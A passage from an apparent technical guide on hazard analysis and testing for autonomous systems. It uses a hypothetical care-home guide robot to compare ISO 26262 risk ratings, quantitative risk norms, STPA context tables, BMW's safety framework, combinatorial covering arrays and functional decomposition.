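| A hose attached to a person becomes entangled with the robot | Language model | Merge with the tubing |
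| A resident reaches for the lift button and loses balance | Fall records | Keep |
| The robot falls down the stairs | Language model | Move to the list for operation outside the domain |
| The robot brakes for a child and the resident leaning on it falls | Language model, after reading the human lists | Keep, and ask what a wet floor or worn brake would add |

Reworded entries, like the one about the hose, make a list look more thorough than it is. If a model produces 200 entries and 40 remain after merging, the team has 40 hazards. When further prompts add rows but no new hazards, the team should switch to another category or source. It should merge two entries only if they involve the same conditions, harm and remedy. Otherwise it may merge the case of the leaning resident into a general entry about braking and lose the detail that made the hazard serious.

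A few entries from outside the stated environment are harmless, and the team can keep them on a separate list. If there are many, such as robots falling downstairs or rusting in the rain, the model is probably drawing on general writing about robots instead of the description. The team should then correct the prompt before trusting the remaining entries.

Blind spots that the model and the analysts share are the hardest to detect, because their lists agree and the agreement looks like confirmation. Engineers and models may have learned from the same standards and textbooks. In another of Siddique's illustrations, everyone misses the same 12 per cent of hazards. Three engineers and a model working independently find the other 88 per cent, and adding a hundred engineers with the same blind spot would not raise the figure. A cleaner who has never read a robotics standard might notice some of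 the hazards they all missed.

The team can also check for hazards that all the lists miss by holding back some of the home's fall records until it has merged the lists. If the merged list has no entry for several of those falls, asking the same model for more hazards is unlikely to help, and the team would do better to spend a day in the corridor with the care staff.

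## Working backwards from harm instead of listing situations

Experts, recordings and language models can all add hazards to a team's list, but none of them can show that the list is long enough. Some engineers therefore start by deciding which harms to prevent, or how often they can accept each one, and then work back to the behaviour that could cause them. A resident can fall beside the guide robot in thousands of different situations, but a limit on falls covers all of them, including those nobody has listed.

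In automated driving, this approach is partly a reaction to the car industry's established method, which requires analysts to consider situations from the start.

### Hazards paired with situations

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, requires a hazard analysis and risk assessment early in development. It uses "hazard" narrowly, for a potential source of harm that a malfunction causes, such as unintended steering. Analysts pair each hazard with the operational situations in which it could occur, such as driving in a convoy, and each pair is called a hazardous event.

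They then rate every event in three ways. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and rises with how often the situation arises. Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and rises as it becomes harder for the people involved to avoid the accident. A table in the standard turns the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A up to D, the most demanding. If none of the ratings is zero, their sum gives the same level: 7 is A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D. Anything lower is "QM", for quality management, so ordinary quality processes are enough. Finally, the analysts write safety goals to cover every event rated A to D.

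Companies rarely publish these analyses. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) is an exception. It covers a truck that shields road workers. The unmanned truck follows a maintenance vehicle along the hard shoulder of a German motorway at about 10 km/h. The table shows four entries from the analysis.

| Malfunction | Situation | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
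|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended steering while a person is driving | Road or motorway with other traffic | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| The parked truck starts to roll | Lorries in the next lane, each hiding the truck from the one behind | S2 | E4 | C2 | B |
| The parked truck starts to roll | Cars in the next lane, with a clear view of the truck | S3 | E4 | C1 | B |
| The truck fails to stop | Somebody is standing between it and a broken-down car | S2 | E2 | C1 | QM |

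The same malfunction gets different ratings in different situations. For example, a lorry driver who cannot see the rolling truck has less time to react but will probably only graze it. A car driver can avoid it more easily but may suffer worse injuries.

Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, used a database to generate such combinations for the same truck. They combined 37 malfunctions with 144 scenes (their text gives 145, but their totals require 144), which made 5,328 events in each of four operating modes, or 21,312 in all. The scenes were coarse; the weather, for example, was either "valid" or "invalid". The database removed events that were impossible, irrelevant or involved more than one failure. Experts judged the remaining 1,462 by hand and classed 750 as hazardous. Judging 1,462 events at five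 minutes each would take about three weeks, even though the vehicle only moves at a jogging pace along a single strip of road.

The standard allows only one failure per event, which could hide accidents that depend on several conditions. Bagschik and colleagues also count operation outside the system's limits as a failure. If the guide robot's makers excluded wet floors, a wet floor and a worn brake would count as two failures, and the one-failure limit would remove the five-condition accident before any expert saw it.

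A precisely described situation is rarer than a broad one, so it gets a lower exposure rating and perhaps a lower integrity level. An analyst who split "wet floor" by room, time of day and type of spill could make every hazard look minor without making the robot any safer. Bagschik and colleagues kept their scenes coarse partly for this reason. They offer no proof that their list is complete and know of no way to measure completeness.

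### Four objections from automated driving

In *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) argue on four grounds that this method suits automated driving badly. Most of them worked for companies developing such systems, so they had practical experience of the problem and a stake in finding a more workable method.

The most familiar problem with listing situations is that nobody can show the list is complete. A conventional function, such as power steering, does a limited job for a human driver, so engineers can bound the situations that matter. An automated driving system has to drive safely from one place to another, and unless its operational design domain is very small, the number of relevant situations is virtually infinite.

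They also object to treating exposure as independent of the system's behaviour. For a conventional car, analysts can estimate exposure from statistics on how people drive, which the function under analysis doesn't change. An automated vehicle chooses its own speed and distance from others, and those choices affect which situations it meets next. A guide robot that moves very slowly near open bedroom doors will seldom have to brake hard for a child. Analysts who rate exposure before anyone has designed this behaviour have to assume what it will be.

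The same dependence makes it hard to define a hazard separately from the situation, including how the car is driven. Suppose a fault limits a car's braking to 4 m/s² on dry asphalt. This is a hazard with a human driver, who relies on the car stopping faster. An automated system that accounts for the fault can slow down and leave more room. If it is also designed to avoid braking harder than 3 m/s² for comfort, it will rarely need more than 4.

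The last objection is that a single exposure rating must cover all times and places, even though snow depends on the season and pedestrians run into the road more often on some streets than others. A system that must assume the same risk everywhere may be needlessly cautious in most places. A system with up-to-date information could adapt to current conditions.

The completeness objection is the least specific, since it applies to any method that needs a list of situations. The points about exposure and braking are more fundamental, and the road-works truck supports them. Stolte and colleagues first gave level D to the goal of keeping the truck behind the hard-shoulder markings. They then limited its steering angle so that it could drift into traffic only slowly, giving other drivers time to react. This design decision changed the rating of the hazard it was meant to address, so the goal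 dropped to level B, while the steering limit itself took on level D.

The truck's developers dealt with this by going back and forth between analysis and design. In the process, they dropped a plan to let the truck drive around obstacles in the right-hand lane because it was too difficult for the project's resources. Warg and colleagues accept that such iteration may work for a simple vehicle but argue that it will not scale to more advanced ones.

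### A budget for harm

Warg and colleagues instead propose a quantitative risk norm (QRN), a set of maximum acceptable frequencies for harmful outcomes. Developers divide outcomes into consequence classes, such as light injuries, severe injuries and deaths, and set a limit for each class. They can add classes for events that hurt nobody, such as a frightening near miss. Warg and colleagues don't specify the limits because they regard how safe is safe enough as an open question.

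Developers then sort everything that could go wrong into incident types. Every possible incident must belong to exactly one type. In an example with invented figures, Warg and colleagues separate collisions with pedestrians and cyclists below 10 km/h from those between 10 and 70 km/h, because faster impacts are more likely to kill. They advise against types that designers cannot use. For example, a separate type for pedestrians with haemophilia would make medical sense, but cameras could not identify these pedestrians.

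Each incident type gets its own maximum frequency, and keeping below it becomes a safety goal. The frequencies must satisfy

f₁ⱼ + f₂ⱼ + … + fₙⱼ < Fⱼ for every consequence class j

where n is the number of incident types, fₖⱼ is how often incidents of type k lead to consequences of class j, and Fⱼ is the limit for that class. To find fₖⱼ, developers multiply the frequency of the incident type by the share of such incidents that end in that consequence.

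The table applies this to the guide robot, with invented numbers per million journeys. An incident belongs to the first type that fits it, so the types do not overlap, and the last type covers all other incidents.

| Incident type | Maximum frequency | No injury | Minor injury | Serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The resident being escorted falls | 4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| The robot hits somebody at 0.5 m/s or faster | 2 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
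| The robot hits somebody more slowly | 30 | 24.0 | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| Any other incident | 40 | 36.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| **Total** | | 61.4 | 12.9 | 1.7 |
| **Limit for the class** | | 100 | 15 | 1 |

The first two classes are within their limits, but serious injuries and deaths total 1.7, above their limit of 1. Falls contribute most, because a quarter of them end in serious injury or death. If the makers reduce the maximum for falls from four to one per million journeys, the contribution from falls drops to 0.25 and the total to 0.95, which satisfies the norm. The resulting safety goal is to keep falls of escorted residents below one per million journeys.

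This goal covers the five-condition accident even if nobody has thought of it. If the accident occurs once in 100,000 journeys, as supposed earlier, it causes ten falls per million journeys, which is ten times the limit for all falls. However, a team could not tell from the goal that the accident exists.

Like ESHA's "other features", the last incident type makes the scheme complete, but an engineer cannot design against it. The shares in the table also need evidence. Warg and colleagues point out that road safety has plenty of it, including national accident statistics, but the makers of a new care-home robot would have much less.

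The fleet of 500 guide robots imagined earlier would make 3.65 million journeys a year, so a limit of one serious injury or death per million journeys would allow more than three a year. Warg and colleagues expect some people to object to setting such numbers openly. They reply that existing standards also allow some risk but leave it implicit in the integrity levels. They also warn that a low total can hide an unfair distribution, for example if a norm is met but nearly all the deaths are of children because children are harder to avoid. The guide robot's makers would face the same objection if most of the falls happened to residents with dementia.

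### From losses to unsafe commands

A risk norm limits how often residents may fall but does not identify what the robot might do to make them fall. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) also starts from harm, and it gives analysts a way to trace that harm back to particular commands. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, divides it into four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
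2. Model the control structure, meaning who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback they receive.
3. Identify unsafe control actions, which are commands that would cause a hazard in some context.
4. Identify loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur or why a safe one might not take effect.

In STPA, a hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions in the system's surroundings. Analysts can therefore assume those conditions instead of listing all the possible surroundings. For the guide robot, the loss is an injury. One hazard is that the robot is too close to somebody to avoid hitting them, and another is that it moves in a way that removes support from a resident leaning on it.

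The control structure includes the software that commands the wheels and brakes, the sensors that send it data, the resident, and the staff who send the robot on its journeys. One of the software's commands is to brake hard. Thomas lists four ways a command can be unsafe.

| Way of being unsafe | Example for "brake hard" |
|---|---|
| Not providing it causes a hazard | A child runs in front of the robot and it does not brake hard |
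| Providing it causes a hazard | The robot brakes hard while a resident is leaning on it |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The robot brakes only when it is already too close to the child |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The robot releases the brake while the child is still in front of it |

These prompts resemble SHARD's "omission", "commission", "early" and "late", with duration added. The main difference is that each entry must state the context that makes the command unsafe. The analyst can then turn the entry into a requirement, for example that the robot must not brake hard while a resident is leaning on it.

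### One command in a context table

Analysts may miss some of these contexts if they rely on inspiration to find them, so an extension of STPA sets them out in a context table. The analyst derives a few variables from the hazards and lists every combination of their values. For each combination, the analyst then asks whether giving the command would be hazardous and whether withholding it would be.

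The analysis of hard braking considers three variables: whether somebody is in the robot's path, whether a resident is leaning on the robot, and whether its grip on the floor is good or poor. With two values each, they make eight contexts, and asking whether braking or withholding it is hazardous in each context makes 16 questions. Two general rules cover all 16. Hard braking is hazardous whenever a resident is leaning on the robot, and withholding it is hazardous whenever somebody is in the path. Neither rule depends on grip, so the eight contexts reduce to four.

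| Somebody in the path | Resident leaning on the robot | Grip | Hazardous to brake hard? | Hazardous not to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Doesn't matter | No | No |
| No | Yes | Doesn't matter | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | Doesn't matter | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Doesn't matter | Yes | Yes |

The last row is a conflict because the robot has no safe choice. An analyst filling in ESHA's worksheet one feature at a time could easily miss it, but here it follows from the two rules. The remedy is to change the design, for instance by making the robot travel slowly enough for gentle braking to be sufficient whenever somebody is leaning on it. In a second table, for gentle braking, grip does matter, because a gentle stop may take too long on a wet floor or with a worn brake. The analyst has now connected the main conditions of the five-condition accident without searching through 69,984 states.

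The table is short because its variables are abstract. If the analyst replaced them with the original factors (six values for other agents nearby, three for the resident's condition, four for the floor's condition and three for robot faults), the table would have 216 rows, or 648 with the three kinds of light. If every nearby agent may be in the path and every unsteady resident may be leaning on the robot, the single conflict row covers 60 of the 216.

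Analysts can connect the two levels with definitions, such as that grip is poor if the floor is wet or slippery with detergent, or if the brake is worn. A computer can then expand the short table into the long one. *XSTAMPP 2.0* describes a software tool that generates context tables automatically and turns the refined safety requirements into a formal specification. Automation helps analysts handle a long list, but it does not add what the list is missing. For example, the oxygen tubing does not appear in the table because neither of the two hazards concerns entanglement.

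The fourth step of STPA gives the analyst a chance to correct the omission of light from the short table, which also looks like the circular pruning described earlier. The analyst asks why the robot might fail to brake for a child. Its software might wrongly register the path as clear because low sun has dazzled the camera or a sensor's report has arrived late, or it might issue the right command and the worn brake might fail to carry it out. The analyst now considers light, floor condition and faults as possible causes, but only for commands already known to be dangerous. How many of these causes the analyst finds still depends on knowledge of the robot and the care home.

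### Whether listing becomes unnecessary

Warg and colleagues say that their norm lets analysts set safety goals without listing hazards and situations. The guide robot's makers could indeed set a limit on falls without listing a single floor condition, but they would still need to show that the robot stays within that limit. Warg and colleagues acknowledge that much of the complexity remains in the design work, where engineers must decide, for example, how hard the vehicle has to be able to brake. They expect engineers to analyse scenarios and failures at that stage.

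In principle, a company could skip listing situations and instead run the finished product and count incidents, but gathering enough evidence would take a large fleet and many years. Engineers in automated driving call this problem the "approval trap". The results would also apply only to the mix of situations in the trial. For example, a low rate of falls in homes where corridors are cleaned at night proves little about the rate in a home where they are mopped before lunch.

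The practical alternative is to measure how often each part of the system fails and combine the results, which takes far less data. But the engineers have to know which situations make the parts fail, and whether any of those situations make several parts fail. They therefore need a list of situations again, but they can now organise it around a few limits.

Experience with the norm was limited when its inventors proposed it. It came out of a Swedish research project whose partners included Volvo Cars. In the project's final report, *ESPLANADE*, Warg (2020) says that the partners validated their methods on example use cases and with prototype tools, and that the methods are not yet complete.

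### What BMW did

BMW combined limits on harm with a list of scenarios to develop and gain approval for its first Level 3 system, which drove in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The paper's figures are illustrative, and some are less realistic for the sake of clarity.

The framework begins much like a risk norm. For each of three levels of injury, the system must cause fewer injuries per hour than human drivers do, with a safety margin. In the paper's example, human drivers are involved in 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours, so the limit before the margin is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

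BMW's engineers then list scenarios and pair them with hazardous behaviours, as ISO 26262 requires. Werling and colleagues know of no approach that can claim to find every scenario. To keep the list manageable, they include only factors that affect the consequences of a behaviour and leave its possible causes until later. For example, they leave out rain at first because they assume that, although it makes late braking more likely, it does not change what happens in the resulting collision.

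Leaving out light, floor condition and robot faults in this way would reduce the guide robot's 69,984 states to 1,944 for each hazardous behaviour. However, a wet floor can make the robot slide and also make the resident more likely to fall when it does. Floor condition therefore affects the consequences too, and putting it back raises the number to 7,776. Werling and colleagues describe a similar overlap on the road, where lorries can be harder to track than cars and may also be worse to hit.

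For a short-lived scenario, they estimate the risk with the formula

injury rate = scenario rate × P(behaviour) × P(collision) × P(injury)

in which each P is a probability given the steps before it. For a lasting situation, such as following a lorry, they instead multiply the share of driving time spent in it by the rate at which the hazardous behaviour occurs. The result leads to one of three decisions, each with an example in the paper:

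- **Accept the risk.** A tree falls just in front of the car about 6 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour of driving. Even if the car never reacts and one collision in ten causes a severe injury, the rate is only 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.
- **Change the product.** If automatic lane changes would need an unrealistically low failure rate, the engineers leave them out.
- **Set a safety requirement.** About once in 50 hours, the car ahead steers around a vehicle that has stopped partly in the lane. If the system never reacted, the rate of deaths would be 2 × 10⁻³ per hour. To bring it down to 10⁻⁹, the system may fail in only one such encounter in two million.

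Two million encounters are too many to stage on a test track, so the engineers use three kinds of sensor and have the vehicle brake when at least two detect the obstacle. In a simpler example, the three sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively in 1,000 encounters. If their failures are independent, the estimated chance that two or more miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. To reach that estimate by testing the whole system, the engineers would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure.

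Werling and colleagues soon drop the assumption that the sensors fail independently. Radar and lidar can both have trouble telling a stationary object from the background, so they may fail together in the scenario with the stopped vehicle. The engineers therefore measure how the sensors perform in each scenario and simulate the combined result. For the partly blocked lane, the simulation gives 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ severe or fatal injuries per hour, about seven times the limit for all scenarios together. The remedy is to limit how much faster the car may travel than traffic in the neighbouring lanes. This supports Warg and colleagues' point about exposure and driving style, since the car becomes safer by approaching the obstacle more slowly rather than by detecting it better.

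The engineers consider rain and the other causes again when they test what affects the sensors. One example examines four factors: the stopped vehicle's offset, its angle, the speed of BMW's car and rain. Changing one factor at a time takes 100 runs and shows no effect from the angle. Trying all 16 combinations of high and low values takes 96 runs and shows that the angle matters, especially at high speed. The first method misses this because it varies the angle only at low speed, where the angle has no effect in the formula Werling and colleagues used to generate the data. A team that varied the guide robot's conditions one at a time would miss the five-condition accident for the same reason.

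BMW's engineers also plan for scenarios they have missed by monitoring cars in use and switching the system off on stretches of road where incidents cluster. Werling and colleagues report that the cars have performed as expected but give no figures. Even if the method has worked well, its domain is small. The traffic-jam system that the paper uses as an example is not designed to operate in rain or at construction sites, whereas a care home cannot exclude spills and visitors in the same way.

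Testing every combination of factors soon becomes impractical as the number of factors grows. Werling and colleagues therefore rely on the principle that a few factors and their simpler interactions usually explain most of a system's behaviour, though the accident involving five conditions would be an exception.

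## Covering combinations of features a few at a time

If an accident depends on only a few factors, a team can find it without examining every complete situation. The team needs a set of tests in which each small combination of values appears at least once, with any values for the other factors. Software testers call this combinatorial testing. A test can be a simulator run, a trial in a corridor or a situation that the team talks through.

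The usual requirement is t-way coverage, which means that for any t factors, every combination of their values appears in at least one test. This covers every single value when t = 1 and every pair of values from two different factors when t = 2, which is called pairwise coverage. A covering array is a table of tests that meets the requirement, with a row for each test and a column for each factor. If each factor has v values, any t columns of the array must contain all vᵗ combinations of values (Sarkar and Colbourn, 2016, *Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays*).

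*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) gives an example array for three on-off switches. The same array works for three features that the guide robot may or may not meet.

| Test | Trailing cable | Open door | Toy on the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no, so four tests cover all 12 pairs, whereas testing every full combination would take eight. However, no test has the cable, the door and the toy together, so this suite will miss the problem if the robot gets stuck only when all three are present.

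The number of tests saved grows quickly with the number of factors. Kuhn and colleagues report that 33 tests can cover every three-way combination of 34 yes/no factors, which have about 17 billion full combinations. *Combinatorial Testing* (Bryce, Lei and colleagues, 2010) gives a pairwise suite of 45 tests for 20 factors with five values each, which have about 95 trillion full combinations.

### Why extra factors cost little and a higher t costs a lot

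These suites are small because every test covers many combinations at once. One test of 34 factors contains 5,984 groups of three. Sarkar and Colbourn set out a short proof of how the number of tests grows. Suppose a tester fills in N tests at random for k factors with v values each. A particular t-way combination has a 1 in vᵗ chance of appearing in any one test, so the chance that all N tests miss it is (1 − 1/vᵗ)ᴺ. The expected number of missed combinations is therefore

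C(k, t) × vᵗ × (1 − 1/vᵗ)ᴺ

where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t factors from k. Once this number falls below 1, some set of N tests must miss nothing, because a suite cannot miss a fraction of a combination.

Each added test shrinks the expected number of uncovered combinations by a constant proportion, while adding factors increases C(k, t) no faster than kᵗ. The number of tests, N, therefore needs to grow only with the logarithm of k. By the formula, 19 tests are enough to cover every pair of values among 10 yes/no factors, 35 are enough for 100 factors, and 51 for 1,000. The best known arrays are usually smaller.

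Raising t by one multiplies the number of tests by about v, since the number is roughly proportional to vᵗ. For 54 factors with three values each, the same formula gives 81 tests for pairs and 17,236 for groups of six. Sarkar and Colbourn reduce the 17,236 to 13,162 by filling in most of the array at random and then adding a test for each combination not yet covered.

### The guide robot in 54 tests

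A pairwise suite for the guide robot needs at least 54 tests, because the nine areas and six values for other agents nearby make 54 pairs, and each test can include only one of these. Counting pairs across all the factors gives a lower minimum. The robot's eight factors have 35 values, which form 520 pairs, and each test covers 28 of them, so covering them all would take at least 19 tests.

Bryce and colleagues describe a common way to build such a suite. The program starts with every combination of values for the first t factors, then adds the other factors one at a time. For each added factor, it chooses values that cover as many new combinations as possible and adds tests only for combinations still missing. For the guide robot, a suite of 54 tests is possible. The analyst numbers the areas from 0 to 8 and the other agents from 0 to 5, in the order of the original table, and writes one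 test for each pair of area a and agent b. The remaining values, also numbered from 0, follow from these formulas, where "mod" gives the remainder after division and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

| Factor | Value in the test for area a and agent b |
|---|---|
| Robot's task | (a + b) mod 4 |
| Floor condition | (2a + ⌊a/4⌋ + b) mod 4 |
| Floor surface | (⌊a/3⌋ + b) mod 3 |
| Light | (a + b) mod 3 |
| Resident's condition | (⌊a/3⌋ + a + b) mod 3 |
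| Robot fault | (⌊a/3⌋ + 2a + b) mod 3 |

A short program can confirm that all 520 pairs appear. At five minutes a test, the team would need four and a half hours, compared with almost three years for all 69,984 states.

The suite still leaves many combinations of three or more features untested. Its only test with a child in the corridor has the robot standing still on a dry floor while it asks a resident for a destination. Area, other agent and task form 9 × 6 × 4 = 216 three-way combinations. Each test covers exactly one, so any suite of 54 tests misses at least 162.

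This suite includes the five-condition accident by luck. In the test for the common room and a child, the robot has a worn brake and is escorting an unsteady resident across a wet floor. The five factors involved have 864 combinations, and the suite covers 54 of them, or one in 16. If the team had listed the failed floor sensor before the worn brake, the formulas would still have covered all 520 pairs but missed the accident.

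The team would need five-way coverage to be sure of including it. For each t, the table gives a lower bound on the size of the suite, which is the product of the t largest numbers of values. For three-way coverage and above, the actual suite may have to be larger.

| t | Minimum number of tests | Hours at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 216 | 18 |
| 4 | 864 | 72 |
| 5 | 2,592 | 216 |
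| 6 | 7,776 | 648 |
| 8 (every state) | 69,984 | 5,832 |

Late discoveries add much less work than they did when the team counted full states. Flickering light would add 23,328 states but only 32 pairs, and the pairwise minimum would stay at 54.

### How many factors interact in software failures

The choice of t depends on how many factors must combine to cause a failure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began studying this in 1999, using reports of failures in several kinds of software. Kuhn and colleagues give the percentage of failures that tests at each value of t could have triggered.

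| Software | t = 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA distributed database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

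The failures in the first five rows occurred naturally, and researchers planted the errors in the last row. In every row, one or two factors were enough to trigger most failures, and no failure needed more than six. A 2019 tutorial from SBA Research, a research centre in Vienna, extends the naturally occurring data to ten sets, including database and operating-system software, and the maximum is still six. NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule. Its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes coverage of all four-way to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", within reason, but adds that it does not guarantee finding every defect.

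One possible explanation is that programs seldom check many conditions at once. Kuhn and colleagues examined 7,685 branching statements in aircraft software and found that 74 per cent depended on a single variable and only 19 statements on more than six. They also suggest that testing and use remove the simple faults first, so those that remain tend to involve more factors. A team that has tested its robot for months should therefore expect a larger share of its remaining faults to involve several factors than in new software.

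The six-factor maximum is weaker evidence than the general shape of the distribution. Failures that need seven conditions would occur rarely and be hard to diagnose, so they could easily be absent from these reports. The number of factors also depends on how analysts describe a failure. The guide robot's accident had five conditions in the original model, but the context table for braking needed only three variables, because "poor grip" covered both the wet floor and the worn brake.

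A more basic difficulty is that NIST counted software failures, but in the guide robot's accident the software may do exactly what its designers specified, and the harm comes from friction and a person's balance. The interaction rule gives little reason to expect such accidents to involve six factors or fewer.

### Learned perception

Neural networks raise a further doubt because they do not work through branching statements. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024) accept in *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods* that many conventional methods for highly trusted software suit autonomous systems poorly, but argue that ideas from combinatorial testing can add confidence.

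Recent experiments give some idea of how much a smaller test suite misses. Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, asked four vision-language models 1,500 questions about pictures. They degraded both the picture, for example with blur, and the wording of the question, for example with typing errors. They used five kinds of change at four strengths for each, which gave 20 versions of the picture, 20 of the wording, and 400 combinations. They ran every question under all 400, so they could count exactly what testing fewer combinations would have missed.

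Two of the models, both from the Qwen family, answered hundreds of questions correctly under every change to only the picture or only the wording. They still got 26 to 29 per cent of these questions wrong under at least one combination of the two kinds of change. A pairwise suite that treats the kind and strength of each change as four factors needs 25 tests. Across the four models, such suites found an average of 51 to 57 per cent of the vulnerable questions. Running the same number of tests, starting with the strongest changes, found 61 to 68 per cent. For the two Qwen models, ordering the tests by where other models had failed found about 80 per cent.

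Pairwise testing therefore missed nearly half of the vulnerable questions, but it can do just as badly on ordinary software. Among the failures in NIST's data that no single factor could trigger, pairwise tests would catch 91 per cent for medical devices but only 48 per cent for the web server. The comparison is rough, because Wan and Wang counted vulnerable questions instead of individual failures. Their models were also fairly small, and none controlled a robot. Because the experiment had only four factors, it could not show whether some perception failures occur only when more than six factors combine.

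Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, predict how a model will perform under larger combinations of changes to its input instead of running them. They tested five models, including one that detects objects in street scenes and one that reads German traffic signs, with one or two changes at a time. If changes act independently, their effects multiply, so a model that stays correct on 90, 80 and 70 per cent of images under three separate changes should be correct on about 50 per cent under all three. Because changes often interact, they trained a second model on the results to predict accuracy under three or four changes. Its overall error was less than 7 per cent, and the method needed 60 to 80 per cent fewer runs of the model under test.

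The two results are compatible because Arif and colleagues predicted average accuracy. In Wan and Wang's experiment, fewer than 0.6 per cent of the Qwen models' answers to the selected questions were wrong under joint conditions, even though more than a quarter of those questions were vulnerable. The guide robot's camera could likewise perform well on average but consistently fail to detect a child in low sun in one corridor.

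### Continuous values

A covering array needs a short list of values for each factor, but speed and distance vary continuously. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing (2025)* shows how hard it can be to choose these values. In its simulations, failures rarely came from one extreme value. One scenario produced failures at distances of up to 84 metres when the difference in speed was mild. Only a couple of factors were involved, so a low t might have been enough, but a tester would have had little reason to pick those values in advance. This also weakens the case for starting with the most severe values, an approach that worked well for pictures.

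The right values for one factor may depend on another. Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues point out in *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling* (2023) that a representative speed for a straight road is not representative for a sharp bend. They use a covering array for the discrete factors, such as vehicle type, and then draw values for the continuous factors at random. In one version, the array also covers ranges of the continuous factors, and the program draws a new value from the range each time.

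Birkemeyer and Schaefer, in *Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, tested these ideas on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Their model allowed 152 trillion scenarios. Covering every feature once took seven scenarios, and covering every pair took 80. They then planted 62 errors in the software, one at a time, and counted how many each suite exposed. The pairwise suites exposed more errors than the seven-scenario suites, but they were also much larger. Random suites of 80 scenarios had a similar median but varied more from one suite to the next. The main advantage of pairwise coverage here was therefore consistency, which matters to a company that will run only one suite. Drawing continuous values at random helped the seven-scenario suites but made little difference to the median for the larger ones.

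### Testing perception, planning and action separately

Engineers can also reduce the number of tests by dividing the system instead of the situations. In functional decomposition, they test each stage of the driving function separately. Amersbach and Winner's version has stages for gathering information, detecting objects, classifying them, predicting their movement, planning a response and carrying it out. Engineers start from a failure of the whole vehicle, such as an avoidable collision, and work back to what each stage must achieve.

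Each stage depends on only some of the factors. Low sun, for example, can dazzle a camera but does not affect the brakes. An invented three-stage division for the guide robot would look like this.

| Stage | Factors that affect it | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Area, floor surface, floor condition, light, other agent, fault | 5,832 |
| Planning | Area, resident's condition, other agent, task | 648 |
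| Action | Floor surface, floor condition, resident's condition, task, fault | 432 |

Dividing the robot into three stages reduces the total number of combinations from 69,984 to 6,912, about a tenth. However, it increases the number of tests needed for pairwise coverage. The three stages need at least 54, 54 and 16 tests, or 124 in all, compared with 54 for the whole robot. Each test of a single stage may still take less effort to run.

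Amersbach and Winner estimated how much decomposition would reduce the number of tests for nine motorway scenarios. Since nobody knew how many factors interact in automated driving failures, they assumed that adequate testing would need between three-way and ten-way coverage. Decomposition reduced the number of tests from 6.8 million to 50,000 for three-way coverage, a factor of about 130, and from 6.7 × 10¹⁴ to 3.1 × 10¹³ for ten-way coverage, a factor of about 20.

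The saving has three sources. Each stage has fewer factors, similar scenarios can share perception tests, and a simpler stage should need a lower t. The first two each roughly halve the number of tests at some levels of coverage and increase it at others. The third provides the largest saving, about tenfold when t falls by one, but Amersbach and Winner had no failure data to support the lower t. They also assumed perfectly efficient suites with no repeated combinations. They argue that choosing different factors and step sizes would change the totals much more than the ratio, and acknowledge that someone still has to show that separate tests can replace tests of the complete system. In their other study, they hoped that methods like this would help close the tenfold gap between the number of simulations required and the number developers could run.

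Testing each stage separately can miss failures that arise when the stages are combined. Suppose a child steps out 60 centimetres in front of the guide robot, which is moving at 0.8 metres per second. The perception test allows 0.4 seconds to detect a person, during which the robot travels 32 centimetres. The braking test allows a stopping distance of 35 centimetres. A robot that uses both allowances in full passes both tests, but it needs 67 centimetres to stop and hits the child. Engineers can prevent this by dividing one overall distance allowance between the stages, but they must first recognise that the stages share it.

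Feedback is harder to deal with. Hard braking may tilt the robot and point its camera at the floor, so the action stage can change what the perception stage receives. A perception test using recordings from a steadily moving robot would never include those images. The five-condition accident is also missed, because no single stage in the table covers all five conditions. Perception leaves out the resident and the task, planning leaves out the floor and the brake, and action leaves out the child.

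How much these interactions matter depends on the system. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety (2025)* models a vehicle whose driving decisions may be less reliable after a perception failure. With the study's failure rates, the combination had little effect on safety, because perception rarely failed and most accidents followed a bad decision about a correctly detected hazard. The effect might be large for a guide robot that often misses transparent objects. Decomposition is therefore a good way to find weak components with little effort, but the team still needs some tests of the whole robot, particularly for combinations that affect more than one stage.

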